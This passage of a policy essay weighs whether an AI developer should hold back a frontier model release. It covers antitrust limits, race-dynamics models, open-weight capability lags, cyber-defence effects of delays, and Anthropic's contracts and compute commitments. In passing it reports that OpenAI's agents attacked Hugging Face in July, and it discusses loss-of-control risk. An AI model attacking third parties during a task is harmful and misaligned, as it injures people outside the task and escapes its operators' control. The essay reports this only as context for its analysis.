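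Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says that his second step would require the US government to grant an exemption from competition law. The Supreme Court said in a 1940 case against oil companies that tacit approval from officials who knew about an agreement could not make it lawful. Signing an accord at the White House therefore doesn't by itself protect companies that go on to agree on launch dates.

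Without an antitrust exemption, each company can still decide on its own to delay a release. Companies can also share safety research, help write technical standards and jointly ask Congress for a law, since the US Constitution protects petitioning the government. Publishing perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, is easier to defend than agreeing on a maximum score.

Companies that meet under an antitrust exemption to discuss slower progress could also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. To reduce that risk, Congress could limit the exemption to specific safety thresholds, require an official at every meeting and publish the records. A law that sets the threshold directly would be simpler, because the companies would not need to reach an agreement.

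### The case against outside limits

Some opponents think that the danger is exaggerated and that the companies asking for rules stand to benefit from them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller companies. Both men had interests of their own, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales and Sacks was defending the administration's policy. They could still be right, because Anthropic would also benefit from a law that slowed down a faster rival.

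Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, developed this objection after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers to use their many lawyers to write the rules and keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would help start-ups only until they were close to catching up with the leaders.

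Independent tests would answer part of this, because government testers can find out when a company exaggerates what its model can do, just as they can when it plays down the danger. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because the testers who know the most about frontier models will often have worked for the developers or hope to. Published thresholds, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would limit the damage a bad regulator could do, but they would also make the regulator slower.

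Trump's main objection is that China could catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he has used this risk to argue for lighter rules and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait set American developers back by the full 90 days with every generation, they would lose a six-month lead in two generations and a twelve-month lead in four.

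The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. These measures make his proposal more consistent than critics sometimes admit, but the speed limit then depends on export controls working. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that China may already be able to steal American models. If so, developing models faster without fixing security would help China too.

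The objection that limits let rivals get ahead is weaker for releasing a model than for training one. A company that delays selling a model can still use it internally and continue its research, so a hold of a few weeks mostly reduces its sales and barely changes who is ahead technically. A hold could affect national security if the American government or its allies needed the model for defence, but an exception for vetted defenders would address that.

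Of the objections to legal limits, the risk of political control is the one that the events of 2026 support best. A government that can stop a dangerous release can also stop one that embarrasses it, or approve a friendly company's model sooner. This risk seems too serious to treat only as a reason for caution about details, as supporters of legal limits sometimes do, because the power would be most valuable to an administration that intended to abuse it. Political control would remain without a statute, though, since officials delayed GPT-5.6 under the existing arrangements. A statute would at least give OpenAI something to challenge in court.

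### Whether Congress will act

Wiblin expected Democrats to hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 midterm elections. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks winning those four votes is possible. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican members of the House.

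Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks Congress could start with measures that both parties already support, such as better protection against model theft, or attach rules to bills that have to pass. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports might also get enough votes. These would make it harder for a company to hide an override, but they wouldn't stop it from releasing the model.

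### Nine days without a regulator

A company that accepts this view should give CAISI the model, the test results and its planned safeguards today, and publicly promise to follow CAISI's recommendation. It should ask CAISI to run the same tests on the rival's product, since government testers may get better access than a competitor can. Any evaluators already working inside the company should be free to publish their own conclusions. The company must not call the rival to agree on a release date.

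In Europe, the developer should send its assessment to the AI Office and keep the model off the market if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. It should tell its three customers that the launch now depends on an outside review, and put that condition in its next contracts.

CAISI may not finish in nine days, and it has no duty to answer. Supporters of outside limits would still want the company to wait, as a drug company waits for approval of a new medicine. But a drug company knows that its competitors need approval too. Without a law, this company would give up sales to a rival that may never have sought anyone's approval, and it would need a reason to think its restraint does some good.

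## Does one company's restraint reduce the danger?

A company that delays a release will lose sales, but the public may be no safer if a rival releases a similar model within days or cuts corners to exploit the delay. Researchers have been modelling races between AI developers since at least 2013, and a few of their assumptions can now be checked against the delays of 2026.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

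Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

*c* − *s*

and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. It makes no difference how careful the losers were.

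Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each would find the other's success as bad as a disaster. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so B scores 0.5 if it drops every precaution. To beat that, A must keep its safety level just under 0.3. A wins, but the chance of disaster is about 70%, whereas A would have been perfectly safe with no competitor.

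Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if A insists on complete safety anyway, but it follows from their scoring rule. A's score falls to −0.2 and B wins. If B knows that A has stopped competing on speed, B can raise its own safety to almost 0.7 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to just over 30%. If B doesn't believe it and continues to take no precautions, disaster is certain. So even in this bleak model, one team's restraint can cut the danger by more than half, provided the rival believes in it and uses its lead to add precautions. A team with these preferences wouldn't choose restraint, because it would lose the race either way.

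The same trade-off gives a general result when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* measures hostility: 0 if it doesn't care who succeeds, 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The cut also adds *ε* to the danger whenever the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams. The gain and the loss balance at

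*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know least about capabilities, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. AI companies can buy each other's products and read each other's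 test scores, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column.

### What changes when launches repeat

No AI company has won anything permanent by launching first. Rival models stay on sale side by side, and the next launch is usually a few months away. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, consider the idea of a definite finishing line speculative and describe a possible "perpetual R&D race" instead. Companies in such a race still want to stay ahead, especially when the gap is small, but they can survive coming second in one round. A later entrant can even benefit by learning from the leader's research and customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that a winner may not keep its advantage, since others can copy, steal or independently rediscover an AI capability.

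For these reasons, a company loses less than team A does by holding back a release alone. The effect on the danger also differs, because in the 2013 model a team that steps back leaves the one decision that matters to a rival, while in a market every model on sale can do harm. A company that waits therefore removes its own contribution to the danger but leaves the others in place.

Askell and colleagues treat careless AI development as a collective action problem that other industries have largely solved. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. AI developers cooperate, in this sense, when each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. They are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful and suffer a lot if everyone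 is careless. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by being careless when others are careful.

A company that holds back a model alone for six weeks loses a limited amount of sales, because products in this market keep overtaking each other. The loss from an open-ended hold has no such limit. Very fast progress would also bring back something like the 2013 race. Askell and colleagues think it would make development more like a single-round game, in which companies have less reason to cooperate, so this defence of restraint weakens if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

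### When a profit-seeking leader would pause

In a newer model, companies have a selfish reason to wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than top speed. Danger appears only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

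Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and that safety advances at 60% of racing speed. Slowing to the speed of safety reduces each firm's profit growth by 40%, or four percentage points a year. Pacing together is at least as good for both firms as racing once racing carries a risk equivalent to a steady 4% annual chance of disaster. But firms may still race even when both would do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, so what each firm expects of the other matters a great deal. At high risk, the outcome in which both always race is no longer stable.

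In their model, a leader may also pause alone. A firm that is behind always races, but a leader may race to a chosen distance beyond safety and then stop until safety or its rival catches up. It needs no promise from the follower, because a weaker AI model adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, similarly suggests that a leader can pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners.

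Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 paper about the effect of firms knowing each other's capabilities. If a firm can build up capability in secret, it can open a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Seeing that a rival is close encourages recklessness in a single race, but when the race is repeated, it lets each firm respond to a rival that breaks away. Since AI companies launch several times a year, the newer result seems closer to their situation, and it supports using outside evaluators who can confirm that a company has paused.

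A company has a selfish reason to pause if a disaster would end its own profits along with its competitor's. An attack that shuts down a hospital wouldn't do that, even if the company's model helped. The selfish case for pausing is therefore stronger for loss of control over AI than for most misuse.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how long a leading country could stop before losing its lead. Gan assumes, based on a scenario, that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a halted leader. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes. Two large American companies may be closer to another of Gan's cases, in which the follower has as much computing power as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months. Gan also finds that some rules that slow only the leader can raise the total risk,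 because the follower catches up when both already have highly capable systems.

### How soon anyone can download the same ability

A company can continue its research while it holds back a release, so the effect of holding back depends on how soon customers and criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. The danger rises most when another developer publishes a comparable model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy with the safeguards removed, and nobody can recall it.

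The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI progress with an index that combines many tests of general capability. Its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, slightly further behind than in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten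 months through most of 2025. An attempt at the network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

Later evidence suggests a lag at the longer end of that range. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, performed as well on hacking tests as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it trailed the US leaders by a wide margin on offensive tasks, and its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

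These figures are imprecise. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which inflates every model's results, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that Epoch's index relies on simple test set-ups instead of the coding tools that models train with. Four months and seven months are both plausible for a particular attack.

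The lag also doesn't measure how much time a hold adds. If Z.ai would reach some ability in November through its own research, delaying an American launch from June to mid-July doesn't change that date. The hold delays Z.ai only if Z.ai learns from the American product, for example by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Even then, the hold would probably add six weeks at most.

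### What six weeks buys, and for whom

A six-week hold keeps an ability from outsiders until the six weeks end or someone else offers it. Events in April 2026 came close to testing this. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release Mythos Preview generally. Epoch AI dates the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April 23, and AISI ranks both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has seen. The two models weren't necessarily equal, but if GPT-5.5 was good enough for an attacker's purpose, Anthropic's restraint delayed that attacker by 16 days, plus the time it took to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

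In the nine-day case, a comparable model is already on sale, so by the same calculation the hold does not delay attackers. It is useful only for the work the company does in that time, such as finishing its filters.

If the company is ahead, its restraint mainly benefits software maintainers who get early access to the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it gained access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At that rate, about 14 times the usual one, six weeks would produce about 590 fixes instead of 42. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The rate would probably fall once the easier bugs were gone, and the model wasn't the only cause, since Mozilla's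 *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also cites big improvements in how its engineers used such models. Even so, this is the best evidence that a few weeks can matter.

A fix protects nobody until users install it, and it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly, but that may no longer be enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes that were public in the code but had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A rush of repairs during a hold therefore helps attackers with an open model find flaws to exploit, unless the maintainers ship updates quickly.

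Suppose a maintainer finds a flaw in week two of the six-week hold and releases the fix in week four. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter could stay exposed until week 17, eleven weeks after the hold ends. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. Six weeks would cover only part of that work, and a hold without early access for defenders wouldn't help them find new flaws.

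Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. When a company holds back its own model, defenders and attackers can still use open ones. When the Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that AI would transform hacking within months, CyberScoop pointed out that attackers could already get capable models through older commercial products, open releases and the black market.

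### How rivals responded when OpenAI slowed down

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. It paused work on its most capable models again in September. Competitors could have taken the chance to speed up, or felt free to slow down too.

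From what is public, OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So a competitor whose business is built on open release also briefly held back a model. There is no sign that Z.ai was following OpenAI, and the model's hacking skills gave it reason enough to wait.

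The PYMNTS headline suggests that Meta was speeding up as OpenAI slowed down. Even if it was, companies plan large training runs and launches months ahead, so a burst of activity in the same week is poor evidence that Meta was reacting to OpenAI. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's September call to pace frontier development, but public support is easy to give. Anthropic did delay its next training run, but it did so more than two months after OpenAI's first pause and cited its own security and alignment work as the reason.

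There is little reason to credit OpenAI's restraint with any of this, or to blame it for making rivals bolder. The stop lasted two weeks, about a ninth of the four-month lag between closed and open models, and a competitor could hardly have changed its plans in that time. So neither Kaplan's claim that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" nor the hope that others will follow a good example has been seriously tested.

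### Which dangers a lone hold reduces

One company withholding its model does the most to reduce harm from the model's own conduct, because that risk is largely separate from the risk posed by a rival's product. The company also has to withhold the model from internal deployment, or it gives up the revenue while much of the danger remains.

For cyberattacks, the value of holding a model back depends on the company's lead over its rivals. A developer with a few months' lead can give maintainers early access so they can repair many flaws before attackers have similar tools. The company in the nine-day case has no such lead, so holding back helps mainly against attackers whom the rival's safeguards would stop.

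Delay alone helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because the human body can't be patched like software. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests with less harm to legitimate defenders. Holding back a model is therefore most useful until its filters work, and much less useful afterwards. The protection lasts only until someone publishes a comparable model without filters. The four to seven months estimated for hacking may not apply here, since AISI says its hacking results can't be carried over to other abilities.

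Holding back a public release helps least, and may do harm, when the fear is that a company will use AI to build much stronger AI out of public view. Even against misuse, according to the essay, delay helps only over weeks or months. Its effect over the next few years is unclear, and in the long term it probably does harm. If the company also slows training and internal use, as the essay recommends, it faces the problem Gan describes, in which a follower catches up when both have highly capable systems.

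## What contracts and financing do to a release decision

A company may accept that holding back a model would make people safer and still say that it can't afford to. It has promised a product to customers, rented computing capacity for years ahead and sold shares to people who expect growth. Some of these commitments are legally binding, but a duty to pay money doesn't oblige the company to release the model. When a company says it has no choice, it may only mean that holding the model back would be expensive.

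When a company breaks a business contract, courts usually make it pay for the other side's loss and seldom force it to do what it promised. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contract is in effect a choice between performing and paying. A company considering delaying a release therefore needs to know how much it would have to pay under each contract if it waited.

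### What customers have bought

AI developers' standard contracts give customers access to a service and largely let the developer choose which models to offer. Neither Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms nor OpenAI's 2025 services agreement promised a named future model by a set date. Both generally limited the company's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic could suspend access if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services, which covers an attack on Anthropic more clearly than a danger to a third party such as a hospital. Amazon, which resells Claude through its Bedrock service, offered credits that year of 10% of the monthly charge if availability fell below 99.9%, and the whole charge if it fell below 95%. These credits compensate customers when a running service fails, so a model that hasn't launched can't trigger them.

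Large customers negotiate their own contracts, and one of the three in the nine-day case may well have insisted on a launch date. But much of Anthropic's revenue doesn't seem to depend on such promises. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the company estimates its yearly sales by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adding twelve months of subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can use less. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, attributes 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $3.3 billion, to two customers, and adds that many large buyers have no long-term contract. Because a buyer without one can move to a rival next month without breaking any agreement, and has no launch date to enforce, Anthropic has more reason to fear losing its business than being sued.

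Stricter vetting would also cost Anthropic some of the revenue it gets from customers who violate its terms of service. Anthropic estimates that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers are probably rival developers training models on Claude's answers, and few may be dangerous.

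The limits on liability bind only the customers who agreed to them, so they don't protect a company against claims from other people its release harms, such as patients at a hospital that attackers shut down. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might not find enough insurance for a catastrophe, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity. The company can roughly cap what it owes customers for a late product, but not what it might owe others for a dangerous one. On legal exposure alone, wrongly holding a model back therefore looks cheaper than wrongly releasing it.

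### When the buyer is the Pentagon

A government can put much more pressure on a supplier than a private customer can. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to remove its limits on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for firms from hostile countries, such as Huawei. Officials raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department applied the label, and Anthropic went to court.

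The contract would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year. The label was the greater threat, since other companies that sell to the military might have had to drop Claude too. But Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the following quarter, so it could evidently withstand the penalty. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the government might have had to give in.

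Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon was objecting to a different policy, Anthropic's rules for customers, which the company did not loosen. The dispute was about the use of a model already in service, so it is only indirect evidence about launches. It does suggest how a government might treat a developer that was holding back a model the military wanted. An order under the Defense Production Act would come closest to forcing a release, because the developer would break the law by refusing.

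### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Compute commitments are by far the largest sums that an AI company owes. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's comes from its registration statement, or S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September 2026 and reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the breakdown:

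| Supplier | Amount | Could Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract and fails to put it right |
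| AMD | Over $20 billion | Unclear |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals come to $413.7 billion. That matches the company's statement that it either could not cancel about 80% of the total or would have to pay for it regardless of use.

Anthropic signed more deals in the autumn, but the table of contractual obligations was still blank when it published its S-1 on October 26, so readers added up the commitments themselves. Mowshowitz and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* both arrived at roughly $800 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added up the contracts with seven named suppliers and got about $637 billion. MarketWatch's total was $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

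Anthropic filled in the table on November 2, with a total of $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $518 billion was therefore an earlier count of fewer deals, and the $800 billion was an estimate that the company's own figure has since replaced. National Law Review notes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that Anthropic left out because the contracts don't fix an amount.

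About $213.8 billion of the official $895.4 billion total relates to deals that one side can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves roughly $680 billion that is firm.

The due dates of a developer's compute commitments matter more for a release decision than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. About $381 billion of that is due in the 39 months after the first year, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace.

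Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. That would pay the first year's bill twice over, even without any sales revenue. Anthropic can pay the bills for 2029 only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money, and it has grown by releasing better models. None of the terms in the table requires it to release any model, but it can sustain the size it has committed to only with a long series of successful launches. It says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before anyone can know what a model trained on that capacity will be able to do.

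### What a six-week delay would cost

One of these contracts is often the basis for alarming estimates. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, for up to $120.5 billion. The fee reaches about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Over a six-week delay that comes to

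$3.1 billion × 12 × (42 / 365) ≈ $4.3 billion

Cancelling wouldn't avoid it. If the 90-day notice period in the September draft still applies, Anthropic would owe about $9.2 billion before it could leave.

But Anthropic pays the $4.3 billion whether it launches or not, so that figure is not the cost of the delay. The company also keeps the machines in use. It treats its computing capacity as a single pool for all its work, and serving customers accounted for less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude accounted for most of the rest. Customers wanted more than it could supply, so capacity set aside for a new model could serve customers waiting for an older one.

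A company that wants to know what a delay costs should compare its income with and without the launch:

cost of delay = *D* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *k* + *L*

Here *D* is the delay in days, *r*₁ is daily revenue with the new model, and *r*₀ is daily revenue without it. The variable *k* is the share of revenue left after the costs of serving and selling, and *L* is the later loss from customers who leave permanently. The fixed fee doesn't appear because it is the same in both cases.

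Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, or $7.7 billion over six weeks. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would lose $774 million of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so the loss would be around $510 million, less than an eighth of the $4.3 billion. The company could recover some of this loss by using the spare capacity instead of short-term rentals. It spent $5.0 billion on those rentals that quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts.

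The later loss, *L*, is harder to estimate and could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If all such growth depended on new launches, a six-week delay would set revenue growth back by six weeks, leaving revenue about 16% below where it would have been. In a quarter that should have brought in $25 billion, the shortfall would be $4 billion, and it would continue until the company caught up. This is close to a worst case, because customers also increase their use of models they already have. Still, a company that expects its rival to take its customers permanently has a legitimate concern. It should base its argument on *L*, which depends on how customers behave, and not on the rent.

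### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The shutdown of Fable 5 gives some idea of how customers behave when a model is withdrawn. Within three days of the model's launch in June 2026, a US export order forced Anthropic to disable it and Mythos 5 for all users. Both were offline for about 18 days, while older Claude models remained on sale.

The financial damage is hard to find. Nearly all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose to $11.6 billion from about $4.7 billion in the first. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters covered by the S-1. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to short-term compute rentals and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term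 compute*).

However, a modest loss would not show in the totals for a quarter when sales more than doubled. At the quarter's average rate, Anthropic took in about $2.3 billion in 18 days. If the missing models would have added a tenth to that, it lost around $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue.

Customers did not leave in large numbers. The number that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to more than 11,900 by the end of September, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth slowed over the summer, which Mowshowitz attributes to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' and to customers' dislike of Fable's data storage rules. Some buyers may also have hesitated to depend on a model that had just been unavailable for 18 days, but that effect can't be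 separated from the other causes using these figures.

The withdrawal didn't release Anthropic from its compute commitments, and suppliers kept signing new ones. Its agreement with Google grew from $111.1 billion in the September draft to about $121.3 billion in November. Investors weren't deterred either, and orders in Anthropic's November flotation came to about six times the shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

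This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose its newest models for a few weeks and survive. A voluntary hold would probably cost more than this one did. Customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5, and they had fewer alternatives because Washington also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same period. Many contracts also excuse a supplier that stops because of a government order, whereas a company that stops by choice may have to argue that its contract allows it.

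The S-1 contains a better test of how investors react to a company's own caution. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* says the company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. After these disclosures, investors paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The pause didn't stop them from buying, though they may not have liked it.

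### Boeing's million-dollar clause

When Boeing sold its new 737 MAX to Southwest Airlines in 2011, the contract tied the aircraft's price to a safety decision. Boeing promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to move from the older 737, according to the final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

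The clause gave Boeing a reason to avoid finding that pilots needed simulator training, though it didn't forbid the training, and it did so years before the aircraft carried passengers. The committee describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. They worried that regulators might require more certification work and training if MCAS was presented as a new function, and they preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Many pilots did not know MCAS existed. It played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing itself recommended simulator training in January 2020, after losses far larger than the discount.

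Southwest's contract was one of several influences. Boeing had made avoiding simulator training a goal for the whole programme, because other airlines wanted cheap training too. But the episode supports what Karnofsky said about Anthropic's old thresholds, that attaching a heavy penalty to a finding puts pressure on the people who make it. A similar clause for an AI model would cut the price if the developer added filters or restricted access. Each engineer who thought the filters necessary would then know how much revenue the developer would lose by adding them.

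Anthropic's financing has a milder version. Under a March 2026 deal, it can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a kind of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate is 9%, but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. The increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $100 of debt would buy about $118 worth of shares.

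These terms penalise low revenue whatever the cause, so describing a dangerous model as safe would save Anthropic money only if the company were close to missing its target. In that case, a six-week hold on a release could trigger the penalty and cost far more than six weeks of sales. Amazon's financing seems safer in this respect because it depends on computing capacity, which Anthropic can add without releasing a model. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that the money comes in instalments of $5 billion, up to $15 billion, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones.

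Suppliers also have reasons to want the launches to go ahead. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply computing capacity. They compete with Claude, and together they brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would find it hard to ignore concerns from one of them, whatever the contract says about launches.

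### Shareholders, founders and staff

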